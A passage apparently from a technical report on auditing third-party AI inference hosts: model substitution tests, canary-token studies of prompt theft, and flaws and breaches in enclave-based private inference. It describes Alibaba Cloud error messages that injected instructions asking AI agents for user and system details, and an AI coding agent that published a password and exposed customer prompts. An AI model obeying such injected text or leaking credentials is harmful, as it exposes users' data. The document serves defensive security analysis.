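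The test is much weaker against a host that cheats only occasionally. If the host uses a different model for a share s of its requests, MMD² falls to s² times its full value. At 10% of requests, MMD² is a hundredth of its full value, and the customer needs roughly a hundred times as many replies to detect the substitution. A host that recognised the test prompts could also answer those honestly and cheat on the rest. The customer should therefore use test prompts that look like its ordinary transcripts and send them through its usual account.

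### What audits have found

In mid-2024, Gao and colleagues tested nine hosts that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Of 31 endpoints (one host's version of one model), 11 gave replies that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, only one or two such results would be expected by chance. The differences could be due to deliberate substitution, coarser rounding or a mistake in the host's software, and the test cannot distinguish between these causes. Such differences were common in the audit, but it is more than two years old and the rate may have changed since.

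Newer work has paid more attention to resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models*, the 2026 audit of resellers with undocumented routes, checked the resellers' replies for the fingerprints of known models. Fingerprinting needs no copy of the weights and can take very few queries. LLMmap, a tool that Zhou and colleagues describe, distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges, even when it did not know the system prompt. Fingerprinting can help a firm that suspects its reseller of sending requests to a completely different model, but a host that uses the right weights and rounds them too coarsely would be harder to catch this way.

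Response times can reveal whether a host uses prompt caching, which means saving the work done on the beginning of a prompt and reusing it when another prompt begins the same way. The second prompt then gets a faster answer. In the second half of 2024, Gu and colleagues audited 17 hosts and detected prompt caching at eight. Seven of the eight shared the saved work between customers, which lets one customer check guesses about the beginning of another's prompt. A customer could test a host for this sharing by sending a prompt from one account, repeating it from another, and checking whether the second answer comes faster.

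### Rounding errors and closed weights

Even with random sampling turned off, the firm cannot reliably check the host by comparing its note word for word with the one from the firm's own copy. If two possible next words are almost tied, a small rounding difference between chips can change which one the model picks, which then affects everything it writes afterwards. The allowance ε is there to tolerate these differences, but it is hard to set. Honest hosts fail the test if ε is too small, and if it is too large, a host can save money by rounding the weights more coarsely without breaking the contract.

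Some interfaces return the probability that the model gave each token, which is more informative than the text alone. According to Zhou and colleagues, a 2025 study by Cai and colleagues found that tests based on text need many queries, and that numerical differences between machines running the advertised model make tests based on probabilities less reliable.

Hosts also have a good reason not to reveal these probabilities. Carlini and colleagues used them to recover a layer of OpenAI's models, and Finlayson and colleagues used them to infer the width of a model's internal layers and to detect when a provider had updated the model. Providers then restricted the features these attacks relied on. This protected their weights but also removed information that customers could have used to check which model they were getting.

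When the weights are secret, the customer has no model to run in step 1 and can only compare the host's replies with ones it saved earlier. This detects a change, but not a model that was wrong from the beginning. The note-taking firm can run the full test on its hosts because it has its own fine-tuned weights, but its clinics don't have them and can only check whether the notes have changed.

### Fingerprints of a model's activations

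A cooperative host can give the customer better evidence. TOPLOC, a 2025 system, has the host record a fingerprint of the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The fingerprint is a locality-sensitive hash, which is designed to stay similar when the activations are similar. An ordinary hash would be useless because a single rounding error changes it completely.

In a simplified example, the two largest activations for some token are 8.13 in position 12 and −5.41 in position 300. An honest host with another type of chip might get 8.12 and −5.41 in the same positions, but a different model would probably have its largest activations elsewhere. The verifier runs the contracted model over the same prompt and reply, then checks whether its activations are close enough to those in the fingerprint. According to Zhou and colleagues, this check can detect changes to the model,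 the prompt or the numerical precision while tolerating harmless differences.

The verifier needs the weights, so a clinic could not do this itself. A host could also cheat, in principle, by writing the note with a cheaper model and then running the contracted model once over the finished text, which is much faster than generating the text one token at a time. The fingerprint would be genuine, but the cheaper model would have chosen every word. To catch this, the verifier would also have to check whether the contracted model was likely to choose those words.

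### Bills for tokens the customer never sees

If the firm has the model's tokenizer, it can count the tokens in its own prompts and in the notes it receives, but not those in the hidden reasoning. Zhou and colleagues report that hidden tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. If a model writes 3,000 hidden tokens and a 300-token note, and the host reports 3,300 hidden tokens, the firm is charged for 300 extra tokens. This raises the total by only 9%, which natural variation between requests would easily hide.

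Neither the two-sample test nor fingerprinting the replies can show whether the count of hidden reasoning tokens is right. A system called CoIn is designed to check the count with the host's help. The host fingerprints each hidden token and combines the fingerprints in a tree of hashes, which lets a verifier check the count without seeing the reasoning. CoIn also checks whether the hidden text is relevant to the question, to detect padding. Its reported success rate in detecting dishonest counts was as high as 94.7%. However, it cannot confirm that the contracted model wrote the hidden tokens.

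### Two million prompts with bait

None of these tests can detect whether somebody copied a transcript, because copying it does not change the reply. The security company Dragos therefore planted canary tokens, fake secrets that nobody has a reason to use unless they have read the prompt containing them. HD Moore, the company's chief research officer, published the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026).

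From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts containing bait to widely used AI services. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, lists the bait as web links, host names, passwords and keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, none of which existed anywhere else. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, explains that the AWS keys worked but opened empty accounts. Because each secret was unique, its use identified the prompt that had leaked.

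Attackers had broken into three hosts, the first in mid-July. None of the hosts knew until Dragos told them.

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest breach in detail. During a few short periods in late October, the attacker stole every request that Dragos sent to one host, including a couple of hundred bait AWS keys. Each key had appeared in exactly one request to that host. Some came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran, so the attacker was probably copying traffic as it arrived. The attacker tried some keys within hours, searched the accounts for files and more passwords, and tried to add new users to keep access. Altogether, the bait keys appeared in tens of thousands of calls to AWS.

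On 1 November the same attacker started using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing tool, to check that the stolen keys still worked. A single rented server used secrets from two of the hosts, which suggests that one attacker was inside both at once.

Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since the hosts processed them alongside the researchers' bait requests. This inference is strong for the late October periods, when the attackers copied every bait request and had no obvious way to tell the bait from other people's requests.

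Some of the stolen requests carried a flag for zero data retention. Even if a host honoured that flag and stored nothing after answering, an intruder could still copy the prompt as it arrived. An enclave would prevent this only if the doctor's phone encrypted the transcript for the enclave rather than for the host's front server.

### Sellers who read the requests

Data also leaked without a break-in when sellers on one marketplace for AI inference offered models at the lowest prices, turned on request logging and collected what customers sent. The sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand, then tested several planted AWS keys from the same machine.

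One of those keys had reached the seller through a different reseller, which had been forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling any customer. The reseller has since told Dragos that it stopped. A contract between the note-taking firm and its own reseller would not bind an unknown Mac owner two steps further down the chain.

Dragos also traced about 2,000 routes that requests took and found several hundred systems it could not identify. One seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. A customer who counts their own tokens could notice the extra ones if they appeared on the bill, but could not learn from the count what instructions they contained.

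### Prompts marked for zero data retention

The Hacker News reports that between July and October, a Chinese AI lab fetched the secret links from more than half of the bait prompts sent to its models. It fetched links from about two-thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or zero data retention, so the marks gave no visible protection. When Dragos sent prompts to American hosts that offered the lab's models, the same program fetched those links too. The prompts must therefore have been going back to the lab from companies that customers might have chosen to avoid it. Later, a program on another cloud tried to download private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only when the prompts had been sent to that lab's models.

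Dragos did not name the lab. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Невідомі отримали доступ до конфіденційних даних користувачів китайського AI-стартапу MiniMax* (2026), citing Reuters, names the Chinese company MiniMax. It attributes to Moore the finding that unknown people accessed confidential data sent to the company, although users had forbidden it to keep their information. The two accounts differ on who read the data. A canary reveals that somebody used a secret and from which address, but an outside researcher may not be able to tell whether the company collected the data itself or an intruder inside the company did.

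When a customer plants bait in a prompt, such as a link, the delay before it is used is important evidence. If the link is opened immediately, that may mean only that the model has a web search tool or that a safety filter checked the address. If it is opened days later, a copy of at least the link must have been stored.

| What happened to the bait | Time after the prompt |
|---|---|
| A thief tested stolen AWS keys | Within hours in some cases |
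| Somebody opened test links from prompts to MiniMax models | 40 to 130 hours |
| Somebody posted a secret link in a workplace chat | 24 days |
| A large American provider was still visiting a link sent once to its search service | More than two months |

The times for MiniMax come from 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*. The workplace chat was on Feishu, a Chinese app called Lark elsewhere. Within two minutes of the post, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters to the provider, so whoever posted the whole link must have had another source. Dragos concluded that they were reading a stored copy of the prompt.

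### How OpenRouter and the hosts responded

The reseller OpenRouter responded on 22 November. It announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three hosts from its platform and notified all customers who might be affected. It also removed 125 endpoints from the list eligible for requests with zero data retention. The researchers had found problems with some of these, and OpenRouter removed others as a precaution. The company says the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

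송 reports that OpenRouter also emailed customers about MiniMax, warning that third parties might have read prompts sent to MiniMax's models and the models' outputs. OpenRouter advised customers to replace their keys, but a clinic could not replace a patient's medical history if that had been exposed.

OpenRouter is now adapting Dragos's method to run such checks continuously. It is also examining network routes to find hosts that forward requests to others, and it will require "appropriate assurances and validation" before restoring an endpoint's status. These measures are a substantial improvement on a label based on hosts' own claims. But the endpoints had kept the label until outsiders tested them, and the announcement does not name the three removed hosts or specify what validation a host will need to pass.

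*Security event* (2026), a notice from Together AI, one of the larger hosts, acknowledges an incident involving some of the prompts the company received in June and July. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, gives the company's explanation. Together had collected samples of customers' prompts while testing its software and stored them in a private online repository. An AI coding agent then published the repository's password in public code. An outsider used it to download the samples, which came from requests to three models and contained five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. According to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*, the outsider then tested secrets found in the samples.

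Together says it had authorization to collect the samples for testing. The leak therefore started with a copy the host made deliberately, and the firm could not have detected that copy from the replies it received.

Novita, another host, published a privacy notice about requests for MiniMax models made through its service. Phala, which sells private inference, published a preliminary incident report. OpenRouter links to both but says not every affected host has made a public statement.

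In a separate case, Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, relied on the host Fireworks AI for some of its AI features. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* on 11 November that Fireworks had disclosed its second security incident, which exposed customer data, including some Notion AI chats. Many of the users who had trusted Notion with their text had probably never heard of Fireworks.

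### What silence means

If the firm planted its own canaries and nobody used them, it would still not know that its hosts had kept nothing. Suppose somebody keeps a share f of all requests and uses the bait in a kept request with probability u. If these events are independent, the chance that n canaries produce no alarm is

(1 − fu)ⁿ

Suppose a host keeps 1% of requests (f = 0.01) and somebody uses the bait in a tenth of those (u = 0.1), so that fu is 0.001. With 200 canaries, there is an 82% chance that none raises an alarm. With 5,000, that chance falls below 1%, which helps explain why Dragos sent so many prompts. If the host stores every request but nobody uses the bait, u is zero and no number of canaries will raise an alarm.

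The bait also has to be something the thief would use. An AWS key attracts thieves who want computing power or passwords, but somebody collecting medical histories might ignore it. The firm could instead invent a patient with an email address that appears in only one transcript. A message to that address would be strong evidence of a leak, but a buyer of medical data might never write to the patients, and someone training a model on the transcripts wouldn't write to them either.

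The firm learns much more from a canary that someone uses than from one that no one uses, but it needs to know where it sent the canary. If the reseller chooses the host, the firm should fix the route for each test and use different secrets for each host. Even then, the leak may have happened at a company to which the host forwarded the request, as the customers of the marketplace's hidden partner discovered. The firm also learns of a leak only after it has happened. It can then stop using the host and warn its clinics, but it can't recover the transcripts.

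### Instructions hidden in a cloud service's replies

Sometimes the evidence is in the reply itself. In early December 2026, a developer using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool found that some error messages contained instructions for AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the developer had been making ordinary queries for about an hour when several services began to fail. Some calls returned a block of English text, 7,153 bytes long, which described itself as coming from an "analysis proxy". It asked the agent for:

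- the user's login name, email address for code changes and public internet address;
- the agent's name and model;
- the location of the project's code;
- the agent's task, instructions, limits and permitted tools.

The developer sent none of this. To check whether somebody had tampered with the connection, he repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate, which was valid for Alibaba's own address. The text also appeared without the official tool, but only if the request included the tool's identifying string. When he altered that string slightly, he got normal error messages again. This points to Alibaba's service as the source, although the tests came from one person's machine and another user could not reproduce the result.

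On 2 December, Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text. It described this as a defence against automated abuse, triggered when an agent made calls at a high rate, and said it would use the information only for security. It promised to stop returning such countermeasures as prompts. Its explanation doesn't fully fit the developer's tests, in which a single request triggered the text, though his earlier hour of heavy use may have caused his account to be flagged. There is no evidence that any agent supplied the information.

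The valid certificate proved where the text came from, but that was no reason for an agent to obey it. The note-taking firm should therefore treat replies from its hosts and suppliers as untrusted text, just as it treats a referral letter, and should not let them trigger actions by an agent with access to patients' records. The role of the identifying string is also a warning for auditors, because someone testing the service with different software would have seen nothing unusual.

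### What customers can deploy alone

Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 published defences and judged that customers could use 20 of them without the host's cooperation. Of the 50, 20 are meant to protect customers from the host or a reseller, but customers could use only six of those without the host's cooperation.

| Aim of the defence | Customer can deploy it alone | Host has to deploy it |
|---|---|---|
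| Protection against the host or a reseller | 6 | 14 |
| Protection against other attackers only | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 20 | 30 |

Most of the 14 defenses in the lower left cell filter prompts and replies, or limit what an agent can do after reading untrusted text. They would help the firm against a malicious referral letter or instructions like Alibaba's, but they wouldn't stop a host from keeping transcripts.

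Of the six defences against the host, one is model equality testing and the other five change the prompt before it leaves the customer. Some replace sensitive words at random, under a form of differential privacy that covers individual words, and one of these uses a small local model to repair the answer. Others keep names, or part of the reasoning, on the customer's machine. For example, the firm could replace a patient's name and address on the doctor's phone and put them back into the finished note.

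However, these methods protect explicit identifiers better than the meaning of a text, and stronger settings make the answers less useful. A note that mentions a rare disease and an unusual job may identify the patient even without a name. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Staab and colleagues showing that language models can infer a person's location and income from ordinary writing, at a fraction of the cost of human analysts. The firm also cannot remove the symptoms and drug doses, which patients would most want to keep private, because the drafting model needs them to write the note.

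None of the 20 defences that customers can deploy alone is cryptographic or hardware-based. The survey includes ten such defences against a dishonest host: eight protocols for computing on hidden data, the proof system zkLLM and Nvidia's protected graphics processors. The host has to run the protocols and produce the proofs, and the processors' protection helps only if the host turns it on and lets customers verify its attestation.

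## Audits and breaches of services that promise private inference

Some hosts turn on their processors' protection and let customers check it. They sell this as private inference. The model runs inside an enclave, where nobody at the host should be able to read the prompts. Recent events show why customers might want more than a contract. Kang (2026) recounts in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that the host Fireworks AI kept data from Notion despite agreeing to zero data retention. MiniMax has acknowledged that its security system saved links from prompts and opened them later, including links from requests that OpenRouter had marked for zero data retention.

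Sellers of private inference offer technical evidence instead of such promises. In November 2026, however, attackers got into two of these companies without needing to break a chip, and could have read customers' prompts.

### One prompt from phone to model and back

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company last updated in October 2026, describes a system that summarises users' messages in the cloud. A request passes through these steps:

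1. The phone gets an anonymous credential, which shows that a genuine copy of WhatsApp is asking but not who is using it.
2. The phone connects through a relay that another company runs, so Meta does not see the phone's internet address.
3. Meta's servers pick an enclave without knowing who the user is. The phone sends a random number, the enclave creates a new pair of keys, and the AMD processor signs a report covering the public key, the random number and the software's measurements.
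4. The phone checks the signature and looks for proof that each piece of software appears in a log kept by the internet company Cloudflare. If a check fails, the phone sends no messages.
5. The phone encrypts the messages for the enclave. A program there passes them to one or more model servers in other enclaves, over connections that the enclaves check in the same way.
6. The reply returns to the phone encrypted, and the enclaves store nothing.

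The relay in step 2 makes it harder to single out one person. An insider who has compromised one of 1,000 machines could steer all of a user's requests to it if they could recognise that user. Otherwise, the machine gets about one request in a thousand, from people the insider did not choose.

The log in step 4 makes it risky for Meta to build a version of the software that leaks messages. Phones would reject that version unless Meta logged it, and logging it would leave a permanent trace. Entries for the basic system image expire after some weeks, and Meta issues a new list of withdrawn software every three hours. The log also includes the identities of processors Meta has authorised, so a key stolen from a chip elsewhere should not be enough to impersonate the service. But Meta acknowledges that the log is a simple list, not a tree of hashes, so outsiders have to trust Cloudflare not to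 rewrite it.

### How the published designs differ

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, works on similar principles but runs on Apple's own chips. Apple logs every production build, and its devices reject servers whose measurements are not in the log. Researchers can run the software in a virtual test environment. Meta offers its programs to "eligible researchers" but keeps the models and system prompts private. It logs hashes of these too, so a researcher could see that a model had changed but not how.

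Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives general design principles for such services and describes two places where the encryption can end. In the simpler arrangement, the host's front server decrypts the prompt and passes it to the enclave, so the host can still read it. In the other, only the enclave can decrypt the prompt. The note-taking firm would need the second arrangement, with encryption on the doctor's phone.

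| Design | Processors | Stage | Who can inspect the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple | In use | Researchers, in a virtual test environment |
| Meta's Private Processing | AMD and Nvidia | In use | Researchers Meta considers eligible, except for models and prompts |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Any with suitable enclaves | Design principles | All parties, if the program is open source |
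| NEAR AI and Phala | Intel and Nvidia | In use | Anyone, since the code is public |

Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI has also published a white paper and said in November that it was testing private inference. Ordinary business customers of the largest AI companies have had little chance to use any of this. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documented confidential inference. Google and Amazon rented out machines with enclaves but did not offer enclave protection through their model services. The paper attributes this to product decisions, since the technology exists. A firm that wants private inference for an open-weight model therefore usually has to go to a smaller company, such as NEAR AI or Phala, or to a reseller such as Venice.

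### Sending encrypted weights to someone else's machine

The note-taking firm also has a secret to keep from its hosts, namely its fine-tuned weights. Here the roles are reversed, and the model's owner is the one who demands an attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the procedure:

1. The firm encrypts the weights and gives the host the encrypted file. The key stays in a key management service, a server that uses keys on behalf of approved programs.
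2. The host starts an enclave with a loader, a general program that can run many different models and contains no secrets of its own.
3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the service an attestation that includes the public key.
4. The service checks the attestation, encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key, and sends it back.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights in its protected memory and begins to answer requests.

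The host carries the messages in steps 3 and 4 but cannot read the key to the weights, because the private key needed to decrypt it never leaves the enclave.

The security of the weights depends heavily on who controls the key service. The cloud company's service is the most convenient, but a thief who takes over the firm's administrator account can change the rule about who may decrypt and then steal the weights. If the firm runs the service on its own machine, it avoids that danger but has to write the attestation check itself, which is easy to get wrong. The firm can also run the key service inside the enclave, so that the key never exists anywhere else. A report by the research organisation RAND requires this for models so dangerous that governments might try to steal them.

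Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when an enclave needs to load the weights. This would help against forged attestations, since a thief would have to present a forged report during one of the short periods when the service is online.

The loader handles the weights and the transcripts, so the firm and its clinics both have reason to read its source code. They also need to know that the host runs a program compiled from that code. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file and can compare its hash with the one in the attestation.

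A clinic may also want to check weights that the firm will not show it. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes that an auditing program test the weights inside an enclave, for example for how well the model resists hidden instructions. The auditor then certifies the score together with a hash of the weights. Later, the model server hashes the weights it has loaded and includes the result in its own attestation. If the hashes match, the clinic knows without seeing the weights that the score belongs to the model it is using, though the score covers only the prompts in the test.

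### Faults that auditors found before launch

Before Meta launched Private Processing, it had the security company Trail of Bits audit the system. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them high-severity. Several would have let a compromised machine pass the phone's attestation check.

Meta's software loaded some settings after the processor had measured it. One Linux setting, LD_PRELOAD, makes a program load extra code when it starts. An insider could have used it to add code that copied every message without changing the measurement. The measurement also left out the tables in which the host describes the machine's hardware to the operating system. A hostile host could have listed fake devices there and given them access to the enclave's memory.

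The check itself also had faults. To learn whether the processor's firmware had the latest security fixes, the phone relied on the version number that the firmware reported, so old firmware under an attacker's control could report a newer number. The phone should have used the number in AMD's signed certificate, which the firmware cannot forge.

Reports were also not tied to a particular connection, so an attacker who broke into an enclave once could have saved its report and keys and used them indefinitely on a fake server anywhere. Meta fixed this by adding a random number from the phone to every report.

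Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems before launch and partly resolved four. It chose to leave the other eight, all minor, and explained why. The full report, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), also lists faults in the public evidence. Outsiders could not reproduce the enclave's system image, one check against the log could fail silently, and log entries never expired. The October version of Meta's paper describes expiry dates for every type of entry. The report also found that the model servers loaded models as pickle files, which can run hidden code.

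Trail of Bits concludes that these were mistakes in building and running the system, not flaws in the idea of an enclave. It expects other companies to make similar mistakes.

### Passing an attestation on to another machine

Adding the phone's random number to each report prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. It does not prevent them from passing on a new one. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, describe a relay attack on services that attest themselves while a connection is being set up. In the simplest case, the report covers only the random number:

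1. The phone tries to connect to the enclave but reaches the attacker's server, and sends it a random number.
2. The attacker opens a separate connection to the real enclave and sends it the same number.
3. The enclave returns a genuine report containing that number.
4. The attacker forwards the report to the phone but supplies their own public key.
5. The phone accepts the report and encrypts the transcript for the attacker, who reads it and passes it to the enclave, so that the reply looks normal.

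To prevent this, the report must cover something unique to the phone's own connection. Sardar and colleagues analysed seven candidates with ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol, assuming that the underlying encryption holds. They asked whether each candidate tied the report to the secret that the two sides agree on at the start, to the keys that protect the rest of the set-up, and to the keys that protect the data itself.

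| What the report covers | Tied to the shared secret | Tied to the set-up keys | Tied to the data keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random number from the client, the server's public key, or one of each | No | No | No |
| An "early exporter" (a value the protocol derives during set-up), alone or with the items above | Yes | No | No |
| Sardar and colleagues' own proposal | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column matters most to the clinic because the data keys protect the transcript. Sardar and colleagues doubt that any report made during set-up can be tied to those keys, so they recommend making the report afterwards, when the keys exist. Trail of Bits had given Meta the related advice to attest a value derived from the messages exchanged during set-up.

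The researchers first notified a vendor in October 2025, and a public catalogue of security flaws listed the problem in March 2026 with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Cocos AI and Edgeless Systems, which make software for enclaves, have published notices about it. Wider press coverage followed in July. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes the finding partly as a diversion attack, in which the client connects to a real enclave on the wrong machine, such as one whose owner has attached an interposer. The finding is instead a relay attack, in which somebody else can read the traffic on the way even when the enclave is on the right machine.

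What a relay attacker needs depends on the design. If the report covers the enclave's public key, the attacker cannot substitute their own in step 4 and has to steal the enclave's private key. Vulners' *CVE-2026-33697*, the catalogue entry for Cocos AI's software, describes such an attacker. *TEE Anchor* argues that well-designed connections are therefore safe unless the key leaks, which under its assumptions takes a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues stress that their attack works without physical access. The disagreement is about whether software inside an enclave can be trusted to keep a key. Anyone who runs their own code there may be able to read the key from memory, and an attacker did run code inside an enclave at NEAR AI in November.

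Sardar and colleagues list Meta's system as vulnerable because, by their account, its reports cover only the phone's random number. Meta's October paper describes reports that also cover the enclave's public key. If the system now works this way, the simple version of the attack fails, and an attacker would need the enclave's private key. Meta's enclaves create new keys for every connection request, so a stolen key should be useful only briefly.

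The researchers also call attested connections one of the weakest links in the technology, because this flaw has a higher severity score than the published attacks on chips. That comparison is not quite fair, because manufacturers exclude physical attacks from what their products are meant to withstand, so WireTap and TEE.fail have no score.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a repair called TLSLatch. It attests that the server's temporary contribution to the key exchange came from inside the protected machine, and holds back outgoing data until that check succeeds. Companies could add it without changing their applications, which may matter more in practice than a small difference in theoretical strength.

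### A break-in through the model server

The prompt is most exposed in step 5 of its path, when the model server must process the decrypted text. NEAR AI's model servers run SGLang, a widely used open-source program. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on 9 November, says that an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang to run their own code on one of these servers. On 8 November, the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those sent in confidential mode.

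The intruder went on to other systems and downloaded the account details of about 100 users. They also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older service that did not use enclaves. Logs exposed two customers' access keys. NEAR AI cut off the intruder's access, replaced its credentials, fixed all its model servers and reported the flaw to SGLang's developers.

In its report, the company blames SGLang. Miller, working from NEAR AI's public code, also traces the breach to NEAR AI's own configuration and proxy. SGLang has a function for updating a model's weights that can run the data it receives as code. Operators are supposed to protect such functions with an administrator's password, but NEAR AI's configuration never set one. The only remaining barrier was NEAR AI's proxy, a program that receives and filters requests, and a bug in it let the intruder's request through.

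No attestation check could have warned a customer, because the enclave was running the approved software and the measurement was correct. The fault was in the approved software itself. NEAR AI also notes in its report that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a vulnerability in the program inside the enclave.

The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI* (2026) reports that NEAR AI did not say whether it had contacted the people whose requests passed through the affected server that day. The browser maker Brave runs some of its Leo assistant's chats in NEAR AI's enclaves, and NEAR AI had not said whether the server handled any of them. Leo users may not have known that NEAR AI was involved.

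### A server in developer mode

Phala sells only private inference, and until November most of its traffic, about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, came from OpenRouter. According to Miller, that traffic stopped after 11 November, and Phala was apparently one of the three hosts that OpenRouter removed after the Dragos study.

The server the attacker read from was running in a developer mode, which bypassed the enclave's protection. The attacker also had to get past Phala's outer defences, and did so through a monitoring dashboard. Miller judges that the enclave should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases in which Phala's live traffic passed through software left in a development mode.

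This failure belongs at step 3, where the customer is supposed to get evidence of how the machine is set up. But a customer who buys through a reseller may never see that evidence. If the note-taking firm's reseller receives transcripts as ordinary text and forwards them to Phala, only the reseller can check the attestation. The clinic would be relying on a check it could not see, as well as a promise it had no way to test.

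### An answer key outside the encryption

Venice, a reseller, offers encrypted chats that pass through enclaves run by Phala or NEAR AI. The app encrypts each prompt for the enclave. It also sends the public key that the enclave should use to encrypt the answer, but this key is outside the encrypted part of the message.

Venice's server rewrites this outer part on every request. An insider at Venice, or an intruder on its servers, could therefore replace the user's key with their own, and the enclave would encrypt the answer for them. The security researcher KTibow, who reported the flaw, added that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction telling the model to repeat everything that came before, which would put the whole conversation in the answer.

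This flaw is at step 6, and the enclave would be running its approved code exactly as written. Nobody has reported a theft by this route, whereas the NEAR AI and Phala cases were real break-ins. In principle, the app could fix the flaw simply by putting its public key inside the encrypted prompt, where Venice could neither read nor replace it.

| Step in the prompt's path | Fault | Service | Consequence |
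|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and checking the machine | Settings and hardware tables not measured | Meta | Trail of Bits found it before launch, and Meta fixed it |
| Connecting to the enclave | Attestation can be relayed | Meta, Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems and others | Shown by formal analysis |
| Checking how the enclave is set up | Server in developer mode | Phala | An attacker could read requests |
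| Running the model | Unprotected update function and proxy bug | NEAR AI | An attacker could read requests for a day |
| Returning the answer | Answer key outside the encryption | Venice | A reported flaw |

### What volunteer auditors saw and missed

Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these smaller companies depend on, a 2025 review of dstack by the firm zkSecurity. Dstack is an open-source framework that Phala and NEAR AI both use. Volunteers do most of the other checking. They download the attestations, compare them with the public code and look for anything the host could change without altering the measurement.

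The volunteers came close to preventing the NEAR AI breach. The company teemoon makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service and has reviewed every system image that NEAR AI has released since July. It noted in August that SGLang's control functions needed no password, and in September that only the proxy blocked outside access to them. It did not notice that one of the functions could run code or that the proxy had a bug, and it later wrote that its audits had missed both steps of the attack.

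In August, three months before the breach, Juraj Bednar, who had written a program that encrypts prompts before they go to Venice, described a weakness in the Phala gateway that decrypts them. His *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026) reports that the gateway ran a development version of dstack and assembled its code each time it started, partly from files saved earlier, instead of running one fixed program that the hardware had measured. Outsiders therefore could not be sure which code was decrypting the prompts. The gateway was not a model server, but this was another case of Phala using development software for live traffic.

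The Venice flaw went undetected for longer. Volunteers had reviewed the relevant code four times since March without finding it, including two reviews by Bednar and one by Miller himself. These reviewers were skilled, and Venice's public documentation described the rewritten key. This suggests that a volunteer review that finds no flaws deserves only modest weight, especially when nobody has recorded which attacks the reviewer tried.

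The most systematic audit so far is *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*, by Kang and his colleagues. According to Kang's summary, it covers six enclave-based systems for AI inference and identifies nine recurring types of failure. In some systems, verification succeeded even though the server was running a different model from the one the user had approved. Others left the generation settings unchecked, or gave no evidence that the main processor and the graphics processor had taken part in the same calculation. The TEE.fail researchers exploited a gap similar to this last one when they used an Nvidia attestation from another computer.

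These findings mean that private inference may not guarantee correctness even when it protects the transcript, so the note-taking firm would still have reason to run model equality tests against a host with a perfect attestation.

### Why a known program can still leak

An attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is harmless. A service's published code could produce the right answer and also write the transcript to a log that the host can read. The hash of the running program would still match the published code.

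Reading the code can reveal an obvious instruction of that kind, but other leaks are much harder to see. To save work, model servers store intermediate results for each conversation in a cache, and they later reuse the same memory. If a server drafting a note for one patient reads a few leftover entries from another patient's consultation, the note may contain traces of that consultation. Every memory access may be valid, in which case the usual tools for finding memory errors would not detect the leak.

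Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property every time it runs, whatever the input. For the leftover-memory problem, the property could be written as

R(h, x, M) = R(h′, x, M) for all h and h′

where R is the server's response, x is the current request, M is the approved model, and h and h′ are any two histories of earlier requests. If this holds, the response depends only on the current request and the model, and nothing from an earlier consultation can affect it. A tester can try thousands of histories, but a proof covers them all.

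Kang's group has built two systems of this kind. One of them, Verity, is a server designed for verification, with proofs that a successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it returns through the encrypted connection of the client who made the request. The approved model is Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

Bastion proves that the compiled version of an existing program, llama2.c, cannot create, change or delete files and can write its output only to one private channel. The proof holds for any weights in the format of Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter version. A backdoored model could still give a harmful answer, but it could not make the program save the prompt to a file.

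| System | What the proof covers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Verity | Responses free of other requests' data and sent only to the right client | Qwen3-0.6B |
| Bastion | No changes to files, and output only to one private channel | Any weights in the Llama-2-7B format |

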